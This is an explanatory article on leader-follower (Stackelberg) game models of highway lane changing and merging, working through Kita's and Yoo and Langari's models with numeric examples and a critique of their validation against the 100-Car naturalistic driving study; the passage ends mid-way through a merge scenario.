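# Stackelberg game models of highway driving and their limits with many drivers and many moves

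## What a leader-follower game is and how it describes a highway manoeuvre

A Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, models a situation in which one player, the leader, commits to an action before another, the follower. The follower sees or anticipates that action and responds to it, and the leader chooses by predicting the response. The idea comes from 1930s economics, where the players were firms. Since 2012, engineers have applied it to highway lane changes and merges, to predict what human drivers do and to plan the movements of automated cars.

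Drivers change lanes fairly rarely, but Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, attribute 5% of all crashes and 7% of road deaths to lane changes. Most lane-changing models describe only the driver who wants to move over. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, object that the driver behind the gap notices that the other driver wants to move over and reacts, sometimes by refusing to let the car in. Whether a lane change is a good idea then depends on a decision the driver behind the gap has yet to make, and game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on what others decide.

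### One merge with two drivers

A car is on an acceleration lane, the short lane where traffic from a ramp gathers speed, and a second car, the mainline car, is slightly behind it in the adjacent highway lane. The merging driver can go, moving into the gap ahead of the mainline car, or wait and join behind it. The mainline driver can yield by easing off, or hold speed and keep the gap closed. For each of the four combinations, each driver has a payoff, a number combining time, comfort and danger that the driver tries to maximize. The numbers here are invented for illustration, with the merging driver's payoff first.

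| | Mainline driver yields | Mainline driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging driver waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the merging driver goes and the mainline driver yields, the merging driver gets ahead and the mainline driver loses a little time. If the merging driver waits and the mainline driver holds, the advantage is reversed. If one goes and the other holds, the result is emergency braking or a crash. If one waits and the other yields, both slow down for a gap that nobody uses.

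A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The merging driver's best response is to go if the mainline driver yields (3 against 0) and to wait if the mainline driver holds (1 against −10). The mainline driver's best response is to yield if the merging driver goes and to hold if the merging driver waits. Neither driver has a dominant action, which is one that is best whatever the other does. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, remark that dominant actions are rare in realistic traffic.

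Suppose first that the drivers choose simultaneously. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has two equilibria in which the drivers do not randomise, go/yield and wait/hold, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. In a third, the merging driver goes with probability 3/14 and the mainline driver holds with probability 3/14. Each driver then expects a payoff of about 0.2, less than the 1 a driver gets by giving way when the other goes ahead. The dangerous outcome, go/hold, occurs about once in 22 merges, and both drivers hang back 62% of the time.

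If the merging driver leads, going makes the mainline driver yield, for a payoff of 3, and waiting makes the mainline driver hold, for a payoff of 1, so the merging driver goes. If the mainline driver leads, holding makes the merging driver wait, for a payoff of 3, and yielding lets the merging driver in, for a payoff of 1, so the mainline driver holds. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the order of play alone determines the outcome. The leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1, so each driver prefers to lead. An engineer who uses payoffs like these therefore decides who gets the gap by choosing the leader.

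That is not true of every set of payoffs. If a lorry is close behind the mainline car, braking for the merging car might be worth −12 to the mainline driver instead of 1. The mainline driver's best response if the merging car goes is then to hold, and a merging driver who leads will foresee this and wait. The leader chooses first, but only among the outcomes that the follower's best responses allow.

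### The definition, and what to do about ties

Let the leader choose an action $a$ from a finite set $A$ and the follower an action $b$ from a finite set $B$, with payoffs $u_L(a,b)$ and $u_F(a,b)$. The follower's best responses to $a$ form the set

$$BR(a)=\{\,b\in B : u_F(a,b)\ge u_F(a,b')\ \text{for all}\ b'\in B\,\}.$$

When each $BR(a)$ contains a single action, written $b(a)$, a Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(a^*,b(a^*))$ such that

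$$u_L(a^*,b(a^*))\ \ge\ u_L(a,b(a))\quad\text{for all}\ a\in A.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own action while the other player's action stays fixed. A Stackelberg leader instead expects the follower to respond to each action $a$ with $b(a)$. The leader therefore works backwards, first predicting the follower's response to each possible action and then choosing the action with the best result.

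The definition needs an extra rule if the follower has two equally good responses. Suppose that in the original table the mainline driver gets 1, instead of −10, from holding against a car that goes, as a driver in a very large vehicle might, while the merging driver still gets −10. Once the merging car goes, yielding and holding are equally good for the mainline driver. The merging driver, as leader, will go and get 3 if they expect the mainline driver to break the tie by yielding, but will wait and get 1 if they expect the mainline driver to hold.

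*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) describes the two standard conventions for ties: the follower breaks them in the leader's favour in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a weak one. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) gives a looser definition that allows any leader's strategy that is optimal under some tie-breaking rule, so both going and waiting would qualify here.

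How much ties matter on a road depends on where the payoffs come from. Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the follower's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 every definite action by the leader has exactly one best response. Payoffs computed from measured speeds and distances will therefore hardly ever tie. Payoffs in round numbers, or with a ceiling on them, easily can, and the modeller then has to state a tie-breaking rule. Bulinski and colleagues find that ties cause serious trouble when the leader's best commitment is a lottery over several actions, as when a security force randomises its patrols, but a merging driver commits to something more definite.

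### What the leader's advantage rests on

Being the leader gives a player an advantage only if the follower observes the leader's action and the leader is bound to it.

The original economic model shows why it matters that the leader is bound by its choice. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946) published it in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (translated into English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*). He studied a market with two sellers, as Augustin Cournot had in 1838 and Joseph Bertrand in 1883, and analysed the case in which one firm moves first. Suppose the price equals 12 minus the two firms' total output and production costs nothing. Firms that choose quantities simultaneously make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one firm leads, it makes 6 units, the follower's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. But once the follower has settled on 3,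 the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting back to 4.5. A follower who thought the leader was free to do that would have made more than 3.

The merge differs because once the mainline driver yields, the merging driver has no reason to take the move back, since going is the best response to yielding. Commitment on the road serves to convince the other driver, who yields because the merging car is coming in regardless. A turn signal does not commit the merging driver because it is easy to cancel, whereas a car already partly across the line is much harder to move back.

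Commitment also makes an empty threat ineffective. The mainline driver might want a reputation for always holding, since a merging driver who believed it would sensibly wait. But once the merging car has gone, the mainline driver would lose 11 points by carrying out the threat, so a merging driver who reasons backwards ignores it. Economists later generalised this as subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be worth following from every point the game might reach. The economist Eric Maskin credits von Stackelberg's model with anticipating that concept by many years.

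Observation is the more fragile condition. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the first move eliminates the first-mover's advantage. If the follower is certain, in equilibrium, of what the leader does, it treats any sign to the contrary as an error of perception and responds the same way whatever it sees. The leader's actual choice then has no influence on the response, so the players are in effect moving simultaneously.

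This eliminates the leader's extra profit in von Stackelberg's model of firms. The effect on the merge is milder, because go/yield was already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game and remains one. But wait/hold is also an equilibrium again, and the order of play no longer determines which of the two occurs.

A mainline driver who sees a car cross the line is unlikely to dismiss it as a misperception, and there are stronger reasons to doubt that a little noise matters so much. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies, and that his game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested people on four versions of a similar game with different signal quality, and reported that experienced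 players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A slightly imperfect view is therefore probably not a serious problem for a leader-follower model, but a mainline driver who has not looked is, because that driver has no first move to respond to.

### Kita's merging game

Early game models of lane changing had no leader. Ji and Levinson credit Hideyuki Kita, a Japanese traffic engineer whose first paper on the subject dates from 1993, with introducing game theory to lane changing, and most later work starts from his. However, *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing* (Arbis and Dixit, 2019) lists a 1974 game model of driver manoeuvres by Prentice, who assumed the payoffs.

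The best-known version is Kita (1999), *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*. Earlier studies had examined how through traffic affects a merging car. Kita pointed out that the merging car also affects through traffic, because drivers in the outermost lane often make room for it. "Giving way" here means moving to the next lane, whereas in the table above it means slowing down.

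Kita modelled the pair as a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game. Non-zero-sum means that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss (both lose in a crash). Non-cooperative means that the drivers make no binding agreement and each pursues a separate payoff, so a driver makes even a courteous-looking move only if it serves that driver's own interests. Each driver forecasts the other's action and chooses the best reply. Kita compared the model with videotaped merges. In a related paper, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita let the drivers randomise their choices. A Japanese grant report, KAKEN's *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1998), describes an extension that also accounts for when and where along the merging section each manoeuvre happens.

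Kang and Rakha later criticised Kita's model for assuming that drivers have perfect information, which is unrealistic for people who know their surroundings only by sight, and that cars keep constant speeds while merging. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, add that the other driver will not necessarily act as the solution predicts, since that driver may be weighing factors the first driver cannot see. This objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to a leader-follower game, where the leader chooses a move by predicting the follower's response.

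Ji and Levinson observe that most of Kita's successors kept to two drivers with two actions each and complete information. They also tended to keep Kita's assumption that the drivers choose at the same time. Arbis and Dixit classify both Kita's game and a 2007 merging model by Liu and colleagues as simultaneous, and defend the assumption by arguing that drivers have too little time to take turns.

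Yoo and Langari took the opposite view. A driver who considers changing lanes looks at the traffic, judges what the others would do, and acts; only then do the others slow down or close the gap. This order of play doesn't depend on which car is in front. They applied it in a model with three drivers. They also write that a Stackelberg game guarantees the best payoff for every player, which is true only if "best" means the best available given the player's place in the order. In the merge, for example, the follower gets 1 even though a payoff of 3 was possible in the game.

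### Two kinds of lane change and two uses for a model

Traffic engineers call a lane change discretionary when the driver makes it for a better position or speed, and mandatory when the lane ends or the route requires it. Kita's work deals only with mandatory changes, as does Yoo and Langari's *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020), the companion to their model of discretionary changes.

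Whether a lane change is optional or necessary affects the payoffs more than the form of the game. A driver who would like to overtake can stay in lane indefinitely and lose little. For a driver on an acceleration lane, waiting gets worse with every metre, because each car let past leaves less road in which to find another gap. A single payoff for waiting can therefore describe the overtaking driver tolerably well, but for the merging driver it is accurate at one moment at best.

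Engineers want such models for two purposes, the first of which is simulation. In a microscopic traffic simulation, a computer moves each car separately, according to a model of its driver, so that planners can study congestion or the layout of a ramp. The game determines how both drivers behave, and errors about individual drivers matter little if the simulated traffic is accurate as a whole.

The other purpose is planning for an automated car. The program makes one player's decisions but can only predict the other's, and its predictions must be right for the particular human in the next lane. The planner in *Lane-merging strategy for a self-driving car in dense traffic* therefore estimates that driver's intention from changes in speed during the merge. Some of this work is still at an early stage of testing on people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mandatory lane-changing decision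 and control method based on game theory*, tried their method with three human drivers in a simulator and call the results initial insights.

Yoo and Langari aim at both traffic flow analysis and autonomous driving, but a model good enough for one may not be safe for the other. Suppose an automated car plans its merge as the leader and goes, while the human in the mainline car also expects to lead and holds. Each has reasoned correctly, but from a different assumption about who moves first, and both receive a payoff of −10. A simulation in which both drivers in every pair agree on who leads will never produce this mismatch.

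Critics of the leader-follower models also object that the games become too hard to compute with more than two or three drivers, and that they treat a manoeuvre as a single decision when it is a series of moves.

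## A three-driver model of discretionary lane changes

Both objections are easier to judge against a particular model. This section uses one that Jehong Yoo and Reza Langari built at Texas A&M University for discretionary lane changes in light traffic. It has three drivers, who each make one decision, and its payoffs are simple enough to work out by hand. Yoo (2012) presented an early version with simulations of two and five vehicles, and Yoo and Langari (2020) gave the full account.

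### Three lanes, three drivers and an aggressiveness index

The road is straight and has three lanes. The leader, P1, is the driver considering a lane change. The followers, P2 and P3, drive behind the leader in the two adjacent lanes, and P2 is closer to the leader. Each driver can go left, straight or right, which makes 27 combinations. A move off the road gets the lowest payoff, so nobody chooses it. The leader considers the cars ahead but does not expect to influence them, and ignores any car too far away to see.

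The two followers also choose in order, because they can get in each other's way. If the leader, P1, moves from the middle lane to the right, the middle lane opens up and both followers may want it. P2 chooses before P3 but has to consider whether P3 will move in too. P2 is therefore a follower to P1 and a leader to P3, and Yoo and Langari describe the three-driver game as two successive two-person games.

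The game determines only which lane a driver takes. Separate parts of the program plot a smooth path, control the steering and accelerator, and calculate how the car responds. The aggressiveness index $q$ represents a driver's temperament. It is 0 for a completely cautious or attentive driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 1 for a completely aggressive or inattentive one. Changing $q$ changes the payoffs in the game. Outside the game, a higher $q$ allows harder acceleration and sharper steering, and it delays the driver's recognition of other cars. An attentive driver notices an intruding car when its nearest front corner crosses a set boundary, while an inattentive driver notices it only when roughly the middle of the car crosses.

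Yoo and Langari concede that aggressiveness and inattention differ, and suggest that inattention may resemble aggressiveness without a purpose. The comparison is reasonable if we only want to know how close the cars come. It suits a leader-follower model less well, because a driver who hasn't looked isn't choosing a move in response to the other drivers. The index also describes a lasting disposition. Yoo and Langari leave out brief distractions, such as a glance at a phone, and assume that nobody's speed changes abruptly during a lane change.

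### Payoffs measured in metres

The payoffs represent two considerations from P. G. Gipps's 1986 model of lane changing, the speed a driver can gain and the risk of a collision. The headway payoff covers the gain:

$$U_h=\min\big(d_r,\ \alpha(q)\,d_v\big).$$

Here $d_r$ is the distance to the car ahead in the lane the driver is evaluating, $d_v$ is the distance a normal driver can see, and $\alpha(q)$ is a factor that depends on temperament. More clear road is better, up to a ceiling of $\alpha(q)\,d_v$. The formula uses clear road as a proxy for the chance to go faster and does not include speed, so a slow lorry 80 m ahead counts the same as a fast car at that distance.

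Yoo and Langari leave open whether $\alpha$ should rise or fall as $q$ rises. Some aggressive drivers tailgate, which calls for a low ceiling, and others want a lot of open road, which calls for a high one. A driver with a low ceiling gains nothing from a longer gap in the next lane and tends not to change lanes, while a driver with a high ceiling keeps looking for a longer gap. The choice of function therefore determines much of what "aggressive" means in the simulation.

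The lane-change payoff covers the risk:

$$U_l=d_r-v_r\,T(q)-D_{suf}.$$

In this formula, $d_r$ instead means the distance to the rival, the car competing for the space in the target lane. The rival is closing in at speed $v_r$, and the prediction time $T(q)$ is how many seconds the driver looks ahead. Yoo and Langari set $D_{suf}$, the distance a lane change requires, to a multiple of the diagonal length of the driver's own car. So $d_r-v_rT(q)$ is the gap that would remain after $T$ seconds if neither car changed speed, and $U_l$ is that gap minus $D_{suf}$. $T$ falls as $q$ rises, so a more aggressive driver expects the rival to close less of the gap.

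The total payoff is the sum,

$$U=U_h+U_l,$$

with $U_l=0$ for a driver who stays in lane.

### Solving the game from the last follower upward

Write $\gamma^1,\gamma^2,\gamma^3$ for the three drivers' moves and $U^1,U^2,U^3$ for their payoffs. The calculation starts with P3, who moves last. For each of the nine pairs of moves that P1 and P2 could make, P3's best responses are

$$S^3(\gamma^1,\gamma^2)=\{\,\gamma^3 : U^3(\gamma^1,\gamma^2,\gamma^3)\ge U^3(\gamma^1,\gamma^2,\xi)\ \text{for every move}\ \xi\,\}.$$

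P2 comes next. For each of P1's three moves, P2 looks up what P3 would do after each possible $\gamma^2$ and keeps the moves that give P2 the most. These form the set $S^2(\gamma^1)$. The leader then compares three numbers, one for each move, and picks the move that achieves

$$\max_{\gamma^1}\ \min_{\gamma^2\in S^2(\gamma^1)}\ \min_{\gamma^3\in S^3(\gamma^1,\gamma^2)}\ U^1(\gamma^1,\gamma^2,\gamma^3).$$

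The two minima express the pessimistic convention for ties, that of the weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

Ties arise in this model because the headway payoff has a ceiling, so two lanes that are both clear beyond $\alpha(q)\,d_v$ are worth the same. Yoo and Langari therefore add a tie-breaking rule. A driver who is indifferent between going straight and changing lanes goes straight, and a driver in the second lane who is indifferent between the first and the third takes the first. Every follower then has exactly one best response to each move, so each minimum is taken over a single response.

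Unlike the two standard conventions, this rule depends on the follower's habits rather than the leader's interests. The leader-follower controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the optimistic (strong equilibrium) convention. For predicting people, Yoo and Langari's rule looks safer, because a driver who gains nothing by changing lanes will usually stay put and has no particular reason to help a stranger.

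### A worked case

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Yoo and Langari. The leader is in the middle lane with a slow car 30 m ahead. The right lane is clear for 80 m ahead, but a rival in that lane is 50 m behind the leader and closing at 10 m/s. The left lane is full, so the leader can only stay or move right. The visibility distance $d_v$ is 100 m, $\alpha=1$, and $D_{suf}$ is 10 m.

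Staying has a payoff of 30, the distance to the slow car. For a cautious driver with a prediction time of $T=10$ s, moving right has a headway payoff of 80 and a lane-change payoff of $50-10\times10-10=-60$, for a total of 20, so the cautious driver stays. For an aggressive driver with $T=3$ s, the lane-change payoff is $50-10\times3-10=10$ and the total is 90, so the aggressive driver moves. The two options have equal payoffs at $T=9$ s. At constant speeds, the rival would reach the leader after 5 s. The move is attractive to the aggressive driver partly because a three-second forecast doesn't include that event.

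So far the leader has assumed that the rival keeps its lane and speed. The model becomes a game once the rival can respond. If the leader moves right, the rival has the leader 50 m ahead in the right lane. The middle lane is then clear for 80 m, which is 50 m to the leader's old position plus 30 m from there to the slow car. No car is coming up behind in the middle lane, so the rival's own lane-change payoff is zero, and the rival compares 80 with 50 and moves to the middle lane. If the leader stays, the rival's lane is clear for 130 m, worth the maximum of 100, and the rival has no reason to leave it.

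A leader who works this out expects the rival to have left the right lane. If $U_l$ counts as zero when there is no rival, moving right is worth 80.

| Leader | Stays | Moves right, rival keeps lane | Moves right, rival takes the vacated lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ($T=10$ s) | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Aggressive ($T=3$ s) | 30 | 90 | 80 |

The cautious driver moves instead of staying when they anticipate the other driver's response. The aggressive driver moves either way. The leader-follower model predicts the cautious driver's move, but a simple safe-gap rule would not, because the driver enters a gap that looks too small, expecting the other car to leave it.

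The example also shows two weaknesses in the payoffs. Setting $U_l$ to zero assumes that the rival gets out of the way in time, but at 10 m/s it has only five seconds to do so. A more careful leader would still count some of the risk. The aggressive driver's payoff also drops from 90 to 80 when the rival leaves, so an empty lane is worth less than one with a car approaching from behind. Capping $U_l$ at zero would fix this second problem, and Yoo and Langari note that positive values of $U_l$ are rare in practice.

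More seriously, the formula lets open road outweigh a collision. If the right lane were clear for 100 m instead of 80 m, the cautious driver would score $100-60=40$ for moving, even if the rival kept its lane, and would pull out in front of a car that the driver predicts will run into the gap. The formula treats each metre of missing space as one metre of lost headway, however little space is left. In the two-driver merge, a crash lost a driver 10 points, far more than anyone could gain, but no term in $U_h+U_l$ has that effect.

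### Tests with two cars

For their first tests, Yoo and Langari reduced the game to two decision-makers, reasoning that a three-person game is a pair of two-person games. Three other cars drove ahead on fixed paths to mark the edge of the scene. Vehicle 1 started in the second lane, and Vehicle 2 started 50 m behind it in the third lane, moving faster. The third lane had slightly more room ahead, to give Vehicle 1 a reason to move into it. Yoo and Langari give the initial speeds as 100 and 130 m/s (360 and 468 km/h), but they almost certainly mean km/h. Vehicle 2 would then close at about 8 m/s, making the situation much like the worked case.

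To measure danger they use a collision index. The program treats each car as a rectangle and looks for a line on which the two rectangles' shadows do not overlap. If such a line exists, the cars are not touching, and the space between the shadows measures the gap. Leaving aside how Yoo and Langari combine the gaps in different directions into one distance $D$, the index has the form

$$I_{col}=e^{-D}.$$

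The index equals 1 when the rectangles overlap and approaches 0 as the cars move apart. Because it depends only on distance, two cars travelling side by side at the same speed can have the same index as two cars about to collide.

They tried four pairings of drivers:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Vehicle 1 moved to the third lane, then Vehicle 2 took the second |
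| Aggressive | Cautious | Vehicle 2 did not try to overtake and kept a safer distance |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | The same exchange of lanes as with normal drivers, but sooner, with the highest collision index |
| Cautious | Cautious | Nobody changed lanes |

The exchange of lanes matches the worked case, in which the second driver moves into the space the first has left. The last pairing is harder to reconcile with that case, since a cautious leader who fully trusted the rival to move away would have changed lanes. Yoo and Langari's cautious drivers may still count the risk from a rival they expect to move away, or the particular distances and prediction times may have kept them in their lane.

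They then drew 100 random starting positions, with Vehicle 1 up to 50 m ahead of a reference point and Vehicle 2 up to 50 m behind it, and ran each one for the three driver pairings in which anyone moved. The index was higher when the cars started closer together, even for normal drivers. When they started more than 50 m apart, it stayed low unless both drivers were aggressive.

Most of these results follow from the way the model is built. A higher $q$ shortens the forecast, delays recognition and permits rougher handling, so smaller gaps are almost inevitable. The tests confirm that the parts work together as intended, but they don't show whether people drive like this. A less predictable result was that pairing an aggressive driver with a cautious one also became dangerous at short distances, because the aggressive driver cut across quickly and the cautious one might not react. In the single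 test that started from 50 m, one careful driver had been enough to keep the index fairly low.

### The comparison with the 100-Car study

To compare the model with real driving, Yoo and Langari simulated a 200 m stretch of three-lane highway with six vehicles on it at a time, about one per 100 m of lane. They counted a crash when the collision index reached 1 and a near crash when it passed 0.5.

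The real data came from *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*, by Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) for the US road safety agency NHTSA. The researchers fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with cameras and sensors and recorded ordinary driving for more than a year, with no experimenter in the car and no special instructions. Virginia Tech (2006), whose transportation institute ran the study, reports totals of 241 drivers, nearly two million miles, 82 crashes, 761 near crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents.

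Yoo and Langari took an aggressiveness of 75% to correspond to the study's inattentive drivers. Their simulation produced these counts:

| | Attentive drivers | Inattentive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 2 |
| Near crashes | 12 | 26 |

The difference between one crash and two is too small to be evidence, but the near crashes are more informative. If the two conditions had the same amount of traffic and the same true risk, chance would split 38 near crashes at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. So inattention, as the model defines it, seems to raise the number of near crashes in the simulation. In further runs, the accumulated collision index also grew with the share of aggressive drivers and when the density increased from six vehicles to eight.

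Yoo and Langari converted the counts into events per million vehicle-miles and found that the model overestimated the real rates to a similar degree in each category. They call the comparison qualitative because they chose both the level of $q$ that represents inattention and the index value that counts as a near crash. Raising the near-crash threshold from 0.5 would reduce the number of near crashes without changing how the simulated drivers behave. The agreement they report is therefore in the pattern, with more crashes and near crashes when drivers are inattentive, and many more near crashes than crashes.

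Even as a comparison of patterns, it is looser than that caveat suggests. Dingus and colleagues found that inattention contributed to 78% of the crashes and 65% of the near crashes they analysed, but they meant momentary states such as using a phone, drowsiness, checking a blind spot or glancing away. Yoo and Langari exclude brief lapses of that kind from $q$. The percentages also don't measure the risk of being inattentive, which depends too on how much of the time people drive that way without incident. Dingus and colleagues make this point about the phone calls and other side activities in their data.

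The events differ as well. A near crash in the field study required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the car's limits. Two cars coming extremely close without anyone reacting counted as a lesser incident, but an index based only on distance would record it as a near crash. A crash in the study could be a tyre striking a kerb, and the police heard about only 15 of the 82 crashes. Of the 69 crashes with complete data, 24 involved a single vehicle and one involved a vehicle in the adjacent lane.

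Dingus and colleagues found no crashes among lane changes that had led to conflicts between a car and the one in front of or behind it, but they found 64 near crashes in which another driver cut in ahead of a participant. Those near crashes would have been a better comparison for a lane-changing model than the totals for all driving. The participants also drove mostly in towns and suburbs, often in moderate to heavy traffic, whereas the model is for lightly congested highways.

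The comparison was unlikely to go badly for the model, since almost any simulation in which inattentive drivers leave smaller gaps would have reproduced the pattern. This isn't evidence against the model as a description of how a driver might reason. Yoo and Langari write that the model needs better validation, and they were preparing a driving simulator that would include human drivers. Neither the two-car tests nor the traffic simulation separately tests the model's distinctive feature, a follower who has to anticipate a second follower.

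### Drivers who do not know each other's payoffs

A leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to predict the follower's response. In most game models of traffic, the players know each other's payoffs. Yoo and Langari instead give each driver a private view of the game, in which that driver is the first leader. While P1 treats P2 as a follower, P2 may be solving a different game in which P2 leads and does not consider P1.

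In the worked case, the leader expects the rival to take the vacated lane because it offers 80 m of clear road instead of 50 m. Suppose the rival is a habitual tailgater with $\alpha=0.4$. The rival's headway payoff is then capped at 40, so both lanes are worth 40, and by Yoo and Langari's tie rule the rival goes straight. The cautious leader moved right expecting a payoff of 80 but gets 20, less than the 30 it would have got by staying. Both drivers calculated correctly, but the leader used the wrong payoffs for the rival.

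Yoo and Langari admit that the followers' predicted responses are "not guaranteed" and that this raises a theoretical problem about equilibrium, which they leave for later work. If the leader guesses the follower's response instead of using the follower's actual best response, the leader's action is best only against that guess, and the two drivers' actions need not be an equilibrium of either driver's game or any other. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025), a theoretical paper on leaders who do not know their followers' intentions, states that a joint solution exists when the follower's best response is known.

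The model is reduced to a decision rule for a single driver, who predicts what two other drivers will do and chooses the best move against that prediction. This may well be closer to what drivers do, and Yoo and Langari defend it as more realistic. But an "equilibrium" in this model no longer guarantees that the drivers' plans are compatible.

The standard way to treat unknown payoffs in game theory is as a game of incomplete information, in which players assign probabilities to the types of opponent they might face. Yoo and Langari credit Talebpour and colleagues with bringing this approach into lane-changing models in 2015. In the worked case, the cautious leader would estimate the probability $p$ that the rival moves away. Moving right is then worth $80p+20(1-p)$, which exceeds 30 when $p$ is more than one in six. That threshold is strangely low for a supposedly cautious driver. It results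 from the mild penalty for danger, so better information about the rival would not correct it.

A simulation can measure how much harm wrong guesses do. In *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, Liu, Masoud and Zhu simulated two cars in a leader-follower lane-changing game, which each car solved using its own estimate of the other's aggressiveness. The car changing lanes was the leader, and the car behind it in the target lane was the follower. Both planned ten seconds ahead, carried out the first 0.7 seconds and planned again. They compared full knowledge with four kinds of error, in which one car knew the other's true aggressiveness and the other car assumed its opponent was either as aggressive or as cautious as possible. They ran 49 combinations of the cars' true aggressiveness for a move into a slower lane and again for a move into a faster one.

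Full knowledge did not give the two cars the best combined result on any of the measures: fuel use, discomfort, the smallest gap and the share of lane changes completed. Much of this is because a leader who wrongly assumes an aggressive rival often gives up on the lane change, and cars that stay in lane keep larger gaps. For the move into the slower lane, only this error gave results that differed from the others by a statistically significant amount, so the ranking of full knowledge against the other errors there means little.

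The direction of the error matters more. In both settings, the combined gaps were largest when the leader assumed the rival was as aggressive as possible and smallest when the leader assumed it was as cautious as possible, although the second difference was not significant for the move into the slower lane. A leader who expects the other car to give way starts the lane change more often and has less room if the other car doesn't yield. In one such run, the leader started across after about three seconds, found no safe path, abandoned the move and succeeded on a second attempt two seconds later.

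The drivers in Liu and colleagues' model had an easier problem than those in Yoo and Langari's. Each driver knew the form of the other's payoffs and who was leading, and was wrong about only one number. Rules against unsafe gaps also limited the effects of a wrong guess. $U_h+U_l$ includes no such protection for a driver who is wrong about what the other driver wants or about who is leading.

An automated car can try to estimate other drivers' dispositions instead of guessing them. Yoo and Langari were developing a scheme to learn these dispositions, and Lin and Tian describe later methods that infer aggressiveness from behaviour or learn lane-changing payoffs while driving. Until such an estimate is good, Liu and colleagues' results favour assuming that a rival is aggressive. This assumption leads to fewer completed lane changes and, for a car trying to enter a faster lane, extra fuel use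 and discomfort from abandoned attempts.

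## Merging and the reduction of traffic to two-driver games

For merges, Yoo and Langari cut the number of players from three to two, with the merging driver as leader and one mainline driver as follower. The merging driver usually has several mainline cars to consider, because it can enter ahead of the nearest one, drop in behind it, or pass the car in front of that one. The model handles these cars one at a time, and the merging driver's choice of speed determines which of them is the opponent.

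### The merging game and the acceleration game

The merging game uses the cars' current positions and speeds, and each player can go left or straight. For the merging driver, left means entering the highway and straight means staying in the merge lane. A mainline driver who goes left moves to the middle lane and leaves the gap free. Yoo and Langari associate going left with denying the right of way in their main text, but in a footnote they treat going straight as the possible denial. Only the footnote makes physical sense. The mainline driver cannot choose to brake in the game, although a separate speed controller can still slow the car.

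If the merging driver does better by staying, a second game follows. This acceleration game has the same actions and payoff formulas, but its inputs are the positions the cars would reach if the merging car sped up or slowed down. In this game, going left means that a merge should be possible after the change of speed. If the merging driver slows down, the rival passes and the next mainline car back becomes the opponent. A merging driver who speeds up may stay ahead of the same rival or move up and face the car in front of it. The program solves the games again at preset intervals until entering gives the merging driver the better payoff in the merging game. If two actions tie, the driver takes the safer one.

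The payoffs are those of the discretionary model with one addition, a cost that the merging driver pays for staying in the merge lane:

$$C_{stay}=D_{suf}+v\,T(q)-d_e.$$

Here $v$ is the merging car's speed and $d_e$ is the distance to the end of the merge lane. Each metre the car travels along the lane adds one metre to the penalty for staying in it, so the model represents the growing pressure on the driver as the lane runs out.

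In another invented example, a car travels at 20 m/s with a prediction time $T$ of 2 s and a $D_{suf}$ of 10 m, and the end of its lane counts as the obstacle ahead when measuring headway. The highway lane is clear for 20 m ahead, and a rival 15 m behind is closing at 3 m/s. Entering is worth $20-(10+6-15)=19$. Staying is worth 110 with 80 m of lane left, 30 with 40 m left and 10 with 30 m left. A driver who turned the gap down earlier will therefore accept an identical one about 35 m from the end.

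Oddly, this cost makes cautious drivers readier to enter now, all else being equal. A cautious driver's longer prediction time raises the cost of entering in proportion to the rival's closing speed, but it raises the cost of staying in proportion to the merging car's own speed, which is nearly always higher. With $T=3$ s, the driver in the example accepts the gap 43 m from the end of the lane. This makes some sense, because a driver who looks further ahead also sees the lane running out sooner. But the cautious drivers in Yoo and Langari's simulations merge last, so either the acceleration game or the effect of temperament on the headway payoff must outweigh this effect.

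### One merge, step by step

In the first of two test scenarios, the merging car starts at the 10 m mark at 70 km/h. The opening onto the highway begins at 50 m and is 100 m long, with another 20 m in which to complete the merge. Three cars in the nearest highway lane, Vehicles 3, 4 and 5, start at 30 m, 5 m and −10 m, all travelling at 80 km/h.

If nobody changed speed, Vehicle 4 would draw level with the merging car just as the opening began, about two seconds into the run, and the merging car would have no room to enter. The merging driver therefore has to change speed. Speeding up keeps Vehicle 4 as the rival, while slowing down lets Vehicle 4 pass and makes Vehicle 5 the rival. Yoo and Langari give 0.1 g as the acceleration below which passengers feel no discomfort and 0.3 g as the limit of normal driving. At a steady 0.1 g, the merging car would be only about 7 m ahead of Vehicle 4,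 measured nose to nose, by the end of the opening. That leaves very little space between the bumpers, so a driver who wants to enter in front of Vehicle 4 has to accelerate harder.

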